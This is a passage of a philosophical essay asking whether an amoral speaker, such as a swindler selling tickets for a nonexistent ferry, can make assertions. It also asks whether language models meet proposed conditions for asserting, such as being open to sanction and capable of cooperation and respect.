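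Hindriks and Kooi also defend the restriction that Ball dislikes. They describe a virtuous liar, who says the opposite of what he knows because it is the right thing to do, such as a woman who is hiding a friend from a murderer and says that he isn't in the house. They think it makes no sense to criticise such a person for not knowing what they assert, since they have a duty to assert something they know is false. Hindriks and Kooi conclude that the knowledge requirement applies only to sincere assertions.

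Ball agrees that lying to the murderer is right, but he thinks there is always something wrong with a lie, even if other considerations outweigh it. A rule that covers all assertions can explain this. Greenberg answers that the rule gives the wrong explanation. If there is anything wrong with the lie, it is that the woman deceives someone, not that she lacks good enough evidence that the house is empty.

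Hindriks makes the "must" moral, but his account still allows amoral agents to assert. A speaker asserts something by expressing a belief, and the duty to be sincere then applies to what she has done. The swindler violates that duty because she expresses a belief she doesn't have, but she still makes an assertion. On Williamson's view the rule helps define assertion, but nothing he says about it makes it moral. To exclude the swindler, someone would have to combine Hindriks's moral "must" with Williamson's claim that the rule is constitutive, which neither of them does, and then add that a speaker has to recognise the rule as moral.

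### What people judge

John Turri's *The Distinctive "Should" of Assertability* (2017) reports two experiments on whether people judge assertions by a standard that differs from morality, prudence, politeness and law. Turri illustrates the difference with a chess player who can win by moving a rook. She should move it, given the aim and rules of chess, but if her opponent is a child who would be crushed by losing, there is also a sense in which she shouldn't.

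In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States read about Maria, a watch collector. Either a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor asks her whether she owns a certain Rolex. Her inventory, which is very reliable but not perfect, lists one. The inventory is right in some versions and wrong in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Maria should say she has the watch. They then rated whether this statement would be false, immoral, irrational, impolite or illegal.

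The average rating for "should" was 6.36 when Maria had the watch and 3.04 when she didn't, although her evidence was the same in both cases. This is a very large difference (2.65 standard deviations). Turri used a regression to estimate how well each judgment predicted the "should" ratings with the others held fixed. Judgments of falsehood were the strongest predictor. When a participant's falsehood rating was one standard deviation higher, their "should" rating was on average about half a standard deviation lower (standardised coefficient −0.555).

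In the second experiment, 104 people read about Angelo, who is camping with his son during hunting season when they hear two bangs. His son asks whether they were gunshots. The average rating for "Angelo should say that they were gunshots" was 5.82 when the bangs were gunshots and 2.55 when they were a vehicle backfiring. The coefficient for falsehood was −0.804.

These results support a separate standard for assertion, but they don't isolate the effect of morality. Participants' ratings of immorality, irrationality, impoliteness and illegality were so closely correlated that Turri averaged them into a single score. In the second experiment he did the same with foolishness in place of illegality. The combined score had a coefficient of −0.366 in the first experiment and 0.024 in the second, where it was not statistically significant. Truth predicted the answers better than this score did.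 Participants also rated Maria's false statement as more immoral than her true one, 3.32 against 1.42, even though she had every reason to trust her inventory, so ordinary people may not separate the standard for assertion from the moral one as sharply as philosophers do.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, raise a more basic problem with studies of this kind. They found that most people take a question about what someone "should say" to be about what is in that person's interest. When they worded the question to prevent this, people overwhelmingly gave answers that fit a norm that doesn't require truth. Turri's data fit the self-interest reading a little awkwardly, because the "should" ratings didn't differ significantly between Maria talking to a neighbour and Maria talking to a prosecutor. But saying something false to either could be against her interests.

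Neither result suggests that people need moral concepts to judge assertions, because an amoral person can understand either standard that participants may have used. The standard was epistemic if they were thinking about truth or evidence, and prudential if they were thinking about Maria's interests.

### Assertion without a norm of its own

Some philosophers deny that assertion has any special norm. Greenberg argues that the psychology of assertion, together with norms that apply to actions in general, can explain everything that Williamson's rule explains.

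Greenberg thinks that earlier attempts to explain what is wrong with asserting that one's lottery ticket has lost failed. Pagin says that the speaker breaks the moral norm against misleading people, since she represents herself as knowing something she doesn't. Greenberg replies that the fault is epistemic rather than moral. Bernard Williams says that the belief she expresses is faulty. Greenberg replies that this criticises her belief but doesn't explain what is wrong with her assertion.

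Greenberg's own explanation is that a person who makes a sincere assertion typically acts on a belief. Someone who tells a tourist that the station is round the corner does so partly because she believes it is. We already criticise people for acting on badly supported beliefs. Greenberg's example is Theresa May, who called an early election in 2017 to increase her majority and lost it. One could say that she shouldn't have called the election because she didn't have enough evidence that she would gain seats. That would be a criticism of what she did, and not only of what she believed. We can criticise someone who gives directions on poor evidence in the same way, without a special rule for assertions. A liar isn't acting on a belief in what she says, so Greenberg appeals to norms against deception to explain what is wrong with lying.

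According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other sceptics, including Herman Cappelen, think general norms of cooperation and rationality are enough to explain whatever norms we find in our practice of making claims. An amoral speaker can follow these norms too when it suits her. Ball notes that the cooperation communication depends on needn't be morally admirable, and might consist only in people's interests happening to coincide.

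If the sceptics are right, a speaker who doesn't care about moral norms can make assertions, because no norm helps to define assertion. Prudential norms still give her reasons. If the swindler, fleeing town, carelessly assumes that the coast road is open and tells her driver to take it, she has acted foolishly by her own standards. But she may see no reason to regret a successful lie. On Greenberg's view, the fault in a lie is deception, and if the norm against deception is purely moral, it gives her no reason that she recognises. On Williamson's view, she has broken a rule of assertion, and she can recognise this even if she doesn't care.

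### Playing only to win

A commitment theorist can still object that the swindler only appears to commit herself. But compare the amoral chess player, who follows the rules because she wants to win and can't win at chess by moving her rook diagonally. In a tournament, she also has to move any piece she deliberately touches on her turn. If she touches her queen and then sees that every queen move loses, she still has to make one of them. Touching the queen binds her, even if neither she nor her opponent thinks it would be immoral to move another piece.

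The swindler's resemblance to a cheat at games does not show that she fails to make assertions. Bernard Suits, whose account Reiland discusses in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, held that to play a game is to accept its rules just because they make the activity possible. A player who wants to win can meet this condition, since she accepts the rules because without them there would be no game to win. A cheat who plans to move pieces while her opponent is away may not. If assertion were a game in Suits's sense, the swindler might not be playing it either. But this would exclude liars in general, including those with a strong moral sense, and everyone in this debate agrees that liars make assertions.

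A better objection is that one can't take on a commitment without understanding obligation. In Alston's account, a speaker *knowingly* makes herself liable to blame. A parrot that squawks "The bridge is closed" doesn't take on any commitment, and nobody would ask it to justify itself. Perhaps the chess player is more like the parrot than she seems. She understands that the arbiter will stop her if she breaks a rule and that she won't get the prize if she loses. On this view, she knows only what will happen to her, whereas an obligation is something one ought to do whatever happens. And if people learn what "ought" means through morality, someone blind to morality may never understand it.

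The objection is right that a player who understood the rules only as a list of punishments would be missing something. But this player understands more than that, since she can tell an illegal move from a bad one. She knows that giving away her queen breaks no rule, even if it loses her the game, and that an illegal move breaks one even if the arbiter misses it. She can also say which of her opponent's moves were illegal, correct a beginner, and agree that a ruling against her was right. She understands what the rules require of her, and she can do so without thinking that she morally owes it to anyone to follow them.

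The swindler can make the same distinctions. She knows that a clumsy lie and a skilful one are equally false, and that the pensioner would be entitled to complain whether or not he ever found out. When a printer tells her that her tickets will be ready on Friday and they aren't, she asks him why he said so, and she doesn't accept "I just felt like it" as an answer. She knows what he was answerable for, though she feels no moral indignation, since she would do the same to him if it benefited her. Marsili leaves open whether a speaker has to undertake her commitment knowingly and intentionally, but the swindler meets even this stricter condition.

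A person can plausibly take on a commitment without moral understanding, as long as she understands that some standard applies to what she does. If all understanding of obligation were moral, an amoral person couldn't understand a lease or the rules of chess any better than an assertion, which is implausible. But suppose an agent learned to avoid illegal chess moves only because a shock followed them, and couldn't tell them from legal moves followed by the same shock. That agent would lack an understanding that a standard applies to its moves, as well as a moral sense.

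## Being open to sanction

Butlin and Viebahn think that something can make assertions only if others can penalise it for making them improperly. For example, if a driver keeps telling people that an open bridge is closed, they will stop listening to her, and some will be angry. Their theory depends less on what a speaker understands than on what other people can do to it. On their theory, an amoral speaker can make assertions if the penalty can harm somebody without a conscience.

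### Two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn hold that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

*The Function of Assertion and Social Norms* (Graham, 2019) gives a definition of function that helps explain the requirement of a descriptive function. Something has the function of doing F if it does F, doing F benefits the system it belongs to, and it persists because of that benefit. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why hearts still exist. An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its function is to be true or informative. A thermometer's reading has one, so this requirement is easy to meet.

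Graham thinks assertion has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. He draws on C. A. J. Coady's story of Martians whose reports turn out to be false whenever anyone checks them. The hearers would have no reason to believe these reports, so the speakers, who make reports mainly to be believed, would have no reason to go on making them. Graham points out that this shows less than Coady wanted, because it rules out only a practice in which every report is false.

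According to Butlin and Viebahn, language models meet the descriptive function requirement only after certain kinds of training. A model trained only to predict the next word may complete "The bridge is" with "closed" because "closed" often comes next. Its outputs may have only the function of being statistically probable. If developers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower goal) for correctness or groundedness in reliable sources, its outputs may acquire the function of being true or informative.

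The requirement that others can sanction an asserter comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Assertion is a social practice governed by norms.
2. A speaker takes part in the practice only if its norms are in force for her.
3. The norms are in force for her only if the people she deals with can sanction her for breaking them.
4. So a speaker can assert only if the people she deals with can sanction her.

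The third step is the most doubtful. Parking rules apply to a diplomat even though his immunity prevents the police from fining him. A defender can plausibly reply that parking rules would have no effect if the police couldn't fine anybody, but this shows only that a practice needs sanctions, not that every participant must be open to them. To show the latter, Butlin and Viebahn also need to claim that a being whom nobody could ever sanction would not be a participant. This seems right for a parking meter but is less clear for the diplomat, who could lose his immunity.

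### What counts as a sanction

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions for being open to sanction:

- the people a speaker talks to keep track of her credibility;
- she is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for her.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the tracking condition, since users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, because developers often adjust a model to give answers that people rate more highly, and these ratings partly reflect how credible the answers seem.

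But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and their feedback changes how it works, but it would be odd to say that they were sanctioning it, or that it made assertions. Nothing that happens to the thermometer matters to it. Butlin and Viebahn don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its environment. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. The journal *Ergo* accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging the systems of that time.

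They conclude that a model without fine-tuning does not make assertions because its outputs lack a descriptive function, and that a fine-tuned model does not because nobody can sanction it. They allow that people can use either kind of model to make proxy assertions, in which a person asserts something through a device.

None of the three conditions mentions morality, and the ferry swindler meets them all. Pensioners tell each other who has cheated them. She knows this and chooses customers who don't know one another. If word got round, she would sell no more tickets, which would be bad for her by any standard. She probably pays more attention to her credibility than most honest people do. Butlin and Viebahn's reason for denying that language models make assertions therefore doesn't apply to her.

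### Lost credibility and blame

When a pensioner finds out there is no ferry, he stops believing the swindler and resents her. Graham treats these reactions as separate ways of keeping speakers honest.

Speakers lose credibility when others remember their lies or hear about them through gossip. In Graham's example, Annie lies to Barney, who finds out and doesn't believe her the next day. If Christine saw this happen or hears about it from Barney, she won't believe Annie either. This is a penalty for Annie as long as she wants to go on influencing what people believe, whether or not she thinks she deserves it.

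Blame seems to require more. In "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson describes resentment as a response to the ill will or indifference that someone's behaviour shows towards us. When we think a person can't take part in ordinary human relationships, we tend to suspend resentment and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Stephen Darwall similarly holds that to blame someone is to address a demand to her, which makes sense only if she can recognise the demand as legitimate and hold herself to it. When the pensioner blames the swindler, he wants her to see that his complaint is justified, not just to stop selling tickets.

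The swindler can agree that her victim is entitled to complain, just as the amoral chess player can agree with a ruling against her. But his complaint gives her no reason to do anything, except to avoid the trouble he might cause. Darwall would probably say that she hasn't recognised the demand. If assertion required speakers to be fit for blame in Darwall's sense, the second premise of the argument against amoral assertion would be hard to resist.

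Some penalties are harder to classify. Graham describes Americans who hold a shop door open for a stranger, get no thanks, and later ignore him when he needs help with a heavy box. They are expressing disapproval, but the stranger has to lift the box by himself whether or not he sees their point. Graham also reports that Jon Elster and Cristina Bicchieri disagree about why people follow social norms. Elster thinks the main reason is shame, whereas Bicchieri gives the largest role to what others may think and do. The norm of truth-telling has little hold on the swindler if Elster is right, but it can have a strong hold on her if Bicchieri is right, because she can dislike what people do to her without feeling ashamed.

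### Which one assertion needs

One argument for requiring blame is that the pensioner has a complaint that a man who overheard the conversation doesn't have, because the swindler was speaking to the pensioner. Anyone, though, can stop believing the swindler, just as people stop believing a clock that runs slow. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments and entitlements involved in speech are directed and interpersonal. If that is right, a theory that mentions only lost credibility leaves out what the speaker owes to her hearer in particular.

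But the debtor need not understand such a debt as a moral one, just as a tenant can owe rent to his landlord in particular without seeing it as a moral debt. So the argument may show that assertion involves more than a risk to one's credibility, but not that it involves being fit for moral blame.

Graham's work suggests a different argument, based on what keeps people telling the truth when their interests conflict. He compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A norm against cheating can change the best choice, because cheats then face guilt or other people's disapproval. Graham thinks a norm of truth-telling does this for assertion. He admits that he can't be certain the norm is needed, since Ruth Millikan may be right that speakers and hearers have enough interests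 in common.

Even if the norm is needed, not everyone has to feel guilty about breaking it. The practice will survive as long as enough people tell the truth and enough people sanction those who don't. The swindler depends on such people, since nobody would buy her tickets if ticket sellers usually lied. A community entirely of amoral speakers is a harder case. Nobody there would feel guilt or moral indignation, so they would have to rely mainly on shared interests and the fear of losing credibility.

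### When telling the truth pays

A simple model shows how far that fear can keep a speaker honest. Suppose a speaker deals with the same hearers round after round. Being believed is worth *v* to her in each round. A false report gains her an extra *g* once. Her hearers detect it with probability *q*, and if they do, they never believe her again. A benefit in the next round is worth *d* times as much to her as the same benefit now, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

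If her hearers go on believing her, her future is worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). By making a false report, she risks losing all of this with probability *q*. Telling the truth therefore pays when

*q* · *d* · *v* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

The condition is the same if she can gain *g* by lying in every round, for as long as she gets away with it.

Let *v* be 1 and *g* be 3, so that a lie gains her as much as three rounds of being believed. If her hearers always detect lies, telling the truth is at least as good for her as lying when *d* is at least 0.75. If they detect half of her lies, *d* must be at least about 0.86, and if they detect one in ten, about 0.97. A speaker whose *d* is 0.8 will therefore tell the truth to hearers who always detect lies, but lie to those who detect only half of them.

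An amoral agent can meet this condition, because it requires only patience and a use for other people's trust. A conscience would add a term for guilt, *c*, to the left-hand side. Guilt doesn't depend on being caught, so *c* isn't multiplied by *q*, and it doesn't depend on there being a future either. The amoral speaker differs most from other people when the other terms on the left-hand side are close to zero.

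The last round is one such situation. The speaker has no future credibility to protect, so any gain makes a lie worthwhile. If her hearers know that the round is the last, they won't believe her in it. She then has nothing to lose by lying in the round before, which her hearers can also work out, and so on back to the first round. Uncertainty about when the dealings will end prevents this backward reasoning, but it also makes the future worth less. If there is only an even chance of another round after each one, *d* can't be more than 0.5. Her future is then worth at most 1, which won't deter her from a lie that gains her 3.

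Undetectable lies are also a problem, because *q* is zero for them. An amoral speaker who profits from lying about her dreams has no reason of this kind to report them accurately.

Finally, the speaker may have no lasting identity. If the swindler can move to another town, take a new name and be believed at once, she loses nothing when people find her out. Strangers can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer for a while. If *d* is 0.9 and detection is certain, she would lose about 2.4 over three rounds of distrust, which is less than she gains from the lie. Over four rounds she would lose about 3.1, which is enough to deter her. Honest newcomers would face the same four rounds.

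In all these cases the amoral speaker has a motive to lie, but her lies are still assertions. Butlin and Viebahn ask only whether losing credibility would be bad for a speaker, not whether it would be bad enough to keep her honest. The model is more useful to her hearers, who need to know when to believe her.

### Speakers with nothing to lose

Some people seem to make assertions even though nobody can punish them for a false one. A dying man tells his daughter that there is money under the floorboards, and he will be dead before she can look. He has plainly told her something, so assertion can't require that others be able to punish the speaker later.

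Butlin and Viebahn's defenders can point out that the dying man's daughter might doubt him on the spot, and that he would mind this. He may also care what she thinks of him after his death. A more general reply is that the theory requires the capacity to be sanctioned. A pianist still has the ability to play when there is no piano in the room. Similarly, the dying man is still the kind of being that others can sanction, even if they no longer have time to do so.

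The same reply covers a speaker whom nobody can identify. Suppose someone pushes an unsigned note under the county engineer's door saying that the bridge has a crack. The engineer can't check the writer's record. According to the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it, and this writer has staked none. The engineer may reasonably give the note less weight for that reason, but the writer has still told her about the crack. This requirement makes better sense as advice about whom to trust than as a condition for asserting.

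Lost credibility also does little for the victim of a false report. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that damage to a software agent's reputation may deter others but doesn't compensate the person harmed. If the note is a hoax and the closure costs a café a day's trade, the owner will want money, and to get it he has to find out who wrote the note. This is a good reason to want speakers to be traceable, but it doesn't make a moral sense necessary, because an amoral hoaxer can pay damages.

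A speaker who doesn't care about his reputation is harder for the theory to explain. Imagine a hermit who tells a passing walker that the bridge is closed. He doesn't care whether she believes him, or whether anyone ever believes him again. He seems to have made an assertion, yet losing credibility doesn't seem bad for him.

A defender could say that the sanction is bad for the hermit even if he doesn't mind it. If his hut catches fire, he will want people to believe him when he shouts for help. This reply works for almost any human, since almost everyone has some need that others can meet only if they believe him. It works less well if the hermit needs nothing from anyone. The defender could then say that he might come to need people again. But if possible future interests are enough, it becomes harder to exclude a machine that might acquire interests later. The defender would have to explain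 why acquiring interests would turn the machine into a different kind of thing but would only give the hermit new wants.

Young children raise a similar doubt. Williams and Bayne say that losing credibility is not bad for a toddler in any robust sense, although toddlers do learn when an adult corrects them, such as by telling them that their "dinosaur" is a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne therefore treat both toddlers and chatbots as proto-asserters, which have only some of the features of asserters or have them only partly. Someone who thinks that toddlers can fully assert things will conclude instead that Butlin and Viebahn's requirement is too strict.

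The requirement is also not enough to pick out asserters. A dog might be trained by its owner to bark when a stranger comes to the door, which gives the barking something like a descriptive function. If the dog barks at nothing too often, the owner stops coming. The dog notices, and it dislikes being ignored. It seems to meet all of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions, though few people would say it asserts that a stranger is at the door. This doesn't refute them, because they present their conditions as necessary, not sufficient. But something has to be added, and requiring a grasp of language or of commitment would exclude the dog without excluding the swindler.

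### Retraining and withdrawing a model

Companies that find a language model unreliable can retrain it or withdraw it from use. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, neither is a sanction on the model unless it is bad for the model. Retraining changes what the model will say, but recalibrating a thermometer also changes its readings, and that isn't a sanction on the thermometer. Withdrawing a model can cost the company a lot of money, so it may well be a sanction on the company.

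*No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for describing why people can't hold AI systems to account, distinguishes two obstacles. "Sanction incapacity" means that nobody can effectively penalise the system, for example because it is not a legal person and can't be sued, fined or imprisoned. One practitioner, trying to imagine a sanction, asked "how would that work?" "Moral incapacity" means that the system can't bear moral responsibility, because it can't understand, experience or internalise consequences.

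An agent can be open to sanction without having a moral sense, since a court can fine or imprison the swindler even if she lacks one. Legal personhood is also a poor guide to whether a penalty is bad for its recipient. A court can fine a company, which isn't conscious, and legislators could in principle make a language model liable to fines without giving it anything to lose. *No One to Blame* adds that better engineering can't remove moral incapacity. Butlin and Viebahn make the weaker claim that there is little reason to attribute interests to current systems.

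According to Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a group of customers, if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss the answers with it, and sanction it. Kun thinks too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions. Chatbots do at least reply when people challenge them, and Williams and Bayne find that advanced ones defend, explain and retract their claims to an impressive degree. They also apologise. In an example from *beyond bullshit*, a user tells Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers was wrong and cost him $130. Copilot says it is really sorry, asks what the topic was, and adds, "Your trust is important to me".

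The swindler could say the same to a pensioner and mean it, because she makes her living from people's trust. If Butlin and Viebahn are right about chatbots, nothing matters to Copilot, so a user who stops trusting it protects himself without penalising it. Retraining wouldn't penalise it either, and might even leave nobody to penalise, since the conversation that produced the wrong answer is over and the new model may have little in common with the old one. If a system cared about something its users could give or withhold, losing their trust could be bad for it. It could then meet Butlin and Viebahn's remaining condition without having any idea that misleading people is wrong.

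## Giving one's word as a moral act

People would say that the pensioner who bought a ticket for the nonexistent ferry took the swindler's word for it, and giving one's word sounds like a moral act. Breaking one's word is more than making a mistake, which is all a thermometer does when it shows the wrong temperature. A selfish speaker can risk her credibility just as anyone else can, but if asserting means pledging something to another person, she may have nothing to pledge.

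### Reid on testimony

Thomas Reid's *Morals* (2011) is a modernised edition of a 1788 essay in which the Scottish philosopher compares testifying with promising. He divides the operations of the mind into solitary and social ones. A man can see, remember or reason alone, but he can testify, command or promise only if another intelligent being takes part. Reid originally wrote that animals can neither "plight their veracity by testimony" (that is, pledge it) nor plight their fidelity by a promise. The modern text says only that animals can't be truthful in what they say, which leaves out the pledge.

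The idea of a pledge suggests an argument against amoral speakers.

1. To assert something to someone is to pledge one's veracity to him.
2. Nobody can make a pledge without the idea of being obliged.
3. The idea of being obliged is a moral one.
4. So a person without moral ideas can't assert anything to anyone.

Some of Reid's remarks support the second premise. David Hume had imagined people in a crude state who would find the duty to repay a loan unintelligible. Reid replies that it seems contradictory for a man to borrow money on condition of repaying it in a few days without any conception of his obligation. He also says that an adult who makes a statement thinks he has a right to be trusted, and that nobody could have this right without an obligation to be trustworthy.

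But Reid doesn't derive testimony from the moral faculty. Boeker (2021) explains in *Thomas Reid on Promises and Social Operations of the Human Mind* that Reid thinks social acts come from faculties of their own and can't be reduced to other mental acts. They require understanding and will, and Boeker infers that a computer can't perform them because it has no will. She also argues that for Reid a social act doesn't exist until the other person responds, so testifying is paired with believing testimony, as promising is paired with accepting a promise. Having a conscience isn't one of these conditions for either party.

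Children are a more direct problem for the argument. Reid thinks they tell the truth and believe what they hear before thoughts of duty or self-interest can influence them. They don't see that lying is base until they have ideas of right and wrong. He could say that young children merely make statements, and that they start to pledge their veracity when they grasp obligation. But he holds that the power to give testimony appears early in everyone, and he doesn't describe an earlier kind of testimony without a pledge.

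Reid believed that every adult has both the power to testify and a sense that lying is wrong. He had never heard of a nation without that sense, and he thought that even robbers and pirates were largely truthful among themselves. He therefore had no reason to ask what would happen if a person had the power without the sense. But his account of the faculties allows for such a person to testify, since the power and the sense develop separately.

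### Inviting someone's trust

The assurance view is a more recent account of what a speaker gives when she gives her word. Suppose a stranger sees a driver turn back from the river. Her turning back is evidence that the bridge is closed, whether or not she wants him to notice. If she tells him that the bridge is closed, then according to Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, she freely and openly assumes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and this makes her utterance a reason to believe it. He thinks this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

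Hearers may still need evidence to recognize that someone is giving them her word. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, proposes that they interpret her act partly by who she is and where they are. The swindler wears a captain's hat, which makes it easy for hearers to interpret the act in this way.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) describes telling as an invitation. A woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it's noon. He doesn't think she has given him any reason to believe it. Hinchman says that he has slighted her, though he wouldn't necessarily have done so if he had overheard her telling someone else. He also doesn't slight her if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and doubts only the watch. Hinchman thinks the best explanation of the slight is that she invited him to trust her and he refused.

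On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer *p* if the hearer recognises that, in asserting *p*, she intends this very recognition to give him access to an entitlement to believe *p*. The entitlement is only prima facie, so other facts can defeat it, and he acquires it only by trusting her. Her intention resembles Grice's third intention, except that Grice's speaker tries to produce a belief, while Hinchman's tries to make an entitlement available. Hinchman's speaker can therefore tell a hearer something she knows he won't believe, as the stonewalling suspect does.

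An opponent of amoral assertion can use this account as follows.

1. To assert something to someone is to invite him to trust one about it.
2. To issue that invitation, a speaker must take responsibility for what he comes to believe by accepting it.
3. Only someone with a moral sense can take that responsibility.
4. So an amoral agent can't assert anything to anyone.

Hinchman himself would reject the first premise, because he thinks a speaker can assert something in front of a person without telling it to him. In his example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that telling her so will start a row. Instead he says, as if thinking aloud, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he believes, but he hasn't addressed her, so she has no special right to demand that he justify it. A speaker can also withdraw the invitation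 without withdrawing the assertion. For example, he might correct a friend on a point of history, then say "Don't take my word for it" and name a book.

This reply allows for amoral assertion but limits its uses. Hinchman admits that speakers seldom merely assert things. If the swindler could only muse about timetables where pensioners might overhear, she couldn't do most of what people use assertions to do.

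But the third premise is weaker than it looks. The responsibility Hinchman describes is mainly epistemic. If someone challenges the hearer, he can ask the speaker for a reason to believe what she told him, and if she has none, she has culpably misled him. The swindler accepted this responsibility when the pensioner asked how she knew and she produced a timetable. Calling her culpable does sound moral, but it is a judgment of what she did, and it can be correct even if she would never judge herself that way.

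An amoral speaker can invite trust even though she has no good will to offer. Someone might object that trust is more than reliance. We rely on a clock but trust a friend, and part of trusting her is assuming that she means us well, so perhaps the amoral speaker's invitation is empty. But a man can invite guests he can't stand. If they learn how he feels, they may complain that he was insincere, but he still invited them.

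### Asserting and promising

Promising is the clearest case of giving one's word, and Watson (2004), in *Asserting and Promising*, compares it with asserting. He finds in Peirce the idea that an asserter commits herself to something's being the case. He is also among the philosophers who think that a promiser exercises a normative power, the ability to create an obligation by communicating that one is doing so. Both the driver and the county engineer, then, bind themselves by speaking. If the two acts are similar enough, their similarity provides a third argument.

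1. To assert something is to make a kind of promise.
2. Nobody can promise without taking herself to be morally bound.
3. An amoral agent can't take herself to be morally bound.
4. So an amoral agent can't assert.

Pruss (2010) explores the first premise in a blog post by comparing the apologies people owe. A promiser may break her promise through no fault of her own, because she had good reason to think she was keeping it. An asserter who says something false on good evidence seems to be in the same position, since she did what she could to speak truly. A liar is like someone who makes a promise and doesn't try to keep it.

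The parallel doesn't make promising the more basic act, though it is attractive. Pruss points out elsewhere that a promiser both creates a moral reason for herself and communicates to the other person that she has created it. This communication is very much like asserting that the reason exists, and without it the other person couldn't sensibly depend on her. Since a promise already contains something close to an assertion, explaining assertions as promises would be circular.

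Promising and asserting may also serve different purposes. In *A Simple Theory of Promising*, Owens (2006) asks why people make and accept promises. He thinks a promiser has to intend to take on an obligation. Many philosophers answer instead that we want information about what will happen, but if that were all we wanted, a promise would be little more than a reliable forecast. An engineer who promises a repair crew an empty road intends to bind herself. A driver who tells a stranger something may only want to save the stranger a wasted trip. She becomes answerable for what she says, even if that wasn't her purpose in speaking.

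The second premise could therefore be true of promises and have no bearing on assertions. It may not even be true of promises. Reid distinguishes the will to become bound from the will to perform. A man who signs a contract he never means to carry out is as bound as an honest man, because he has chosen to give the other party a right. The swindler can make the same choice. When she promises a refund within a week, she knows that the pensioner will then have a claim against her, and she wants him to know it too, because that calms him. It is harder to say whether she has to regard his claim as a moral one, but a person who could bind herself only by contract would still be able to bind herself.

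### Reasonable effort

Pruss's definition of assertion brings in morality differently. In his example, the owner of an automated house opens a window by insulting a politician in front of a guest. The owner asserts the insult to her if he deliberately says it, knowing that she and a reasonable person would take it as an assertion, and makes no reasonable effort to find a way to clarify that it isn't one.

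The definition mentions a reasonable person as well as the guest because guests can have strange beliefs. Suppose the guest believes, unreasonably, that nearly everyone controls their house with political slogans. She won't take the owner's words as an assertion, so he has nothing to clarify. Or suppose she is paranoid, and when he says "Please open the window" to the house, she hears a coded attack on the government. He hasn't asserted any such thing, because no reasonable person would hear his words that way.

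Pruss requires the speaker to try, but not to succeed. The owner might feel so faint that he can say only one sentence, and he might need that sentence for the window. If he has tried to think of a way to warn his guest and found none, Pruss says he has neither lied nor asserted anything.

How much effort is reasonable presumably depends on what is at stake for the guest and how hard it is to warn her, which is why Pruss calls the notion morally loaded. He concludes that if promising has the same structure as asserting, nobody can explain what a promise is without using a moral concept. Theories that explain morality as a kind of contract would then be circular.

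An opponent of amoral assertion might add that a speaker must understand the concepts that define her act. But the owner can fail to make a reasonable effort without understanding what counts as reasonable, just as a tourist can break a parking rule he has never heard of. The swindler falls short by any standard of reasonableness, because she makes no effort to explain that she isn't really telling anyone about a ferry.

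A moral sense matters more to someone who is trying *not* to assert. Suppose an amoral owner mutters "that's for the window" while his guest is coughing. To know whether he has done enough, he would have to judge how much her misunderstanding matters, and he may be bad at that. He could learn to predict when guests complain, but he would probably make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. If so, he will sometimes think he has only opened a window when he has also insulted a politician. On Pruss's account, an amoral speaker may therefore make more assertions than he realises.

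### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari's argument about language models is the most developed of those that give assertion a moral basis. It begins with Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should make the contribution that the conversation's accepted purpose requires at that stage. Under its four maxims, speakers should be informative, say only what they know, be relevant and be clear. The principle is meant to explain why people understand each other so well. If a tourist asks where she can eat and a local answers, "There's a café by the bridge", she concludes that it is open, although he didn't say so. Philosophers call what he implies an implicature.

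Almotahari takes cooperative speakers to be disposed to follow this principle, not to follow it by luck. He then argues in six steps.

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. A speaker can assert only if it is able to pass on knowledge as the paradigm cases of successful assertion do.
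5. Nothing can pass on knowledge like that unless it is able to cooperate in conversation.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

He was writing in April 2025, about systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

In support of the fourth step, Almotahari compares a successful assertion to a pure sample of gold, from which a chemist can learn what gold is. The speaker in a successful assertion knows what she is talking about and speaks because she wants to get things right for her hearer, who learns from her as a result. The fifth step is that this kind of success depends on cooperation, as success in other joint activities does. If the hearer discovers that the speaker was indifferent to what he wanted to know, he loses the justification that her word would otherwise have given him. He may still learn something from her if he has separate evidence that she is reliable, but only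 in the way he would learn the time from a clock.

#### Closing the tab

Almotahari supports the second step indirectly, by asking what users owe to a chatbot. The reasoning is roughly this.

1. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect ought to return it.
2. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, he would owe it discursive respect.
3. He owes it none.
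4. So it has no discursive respect for him.

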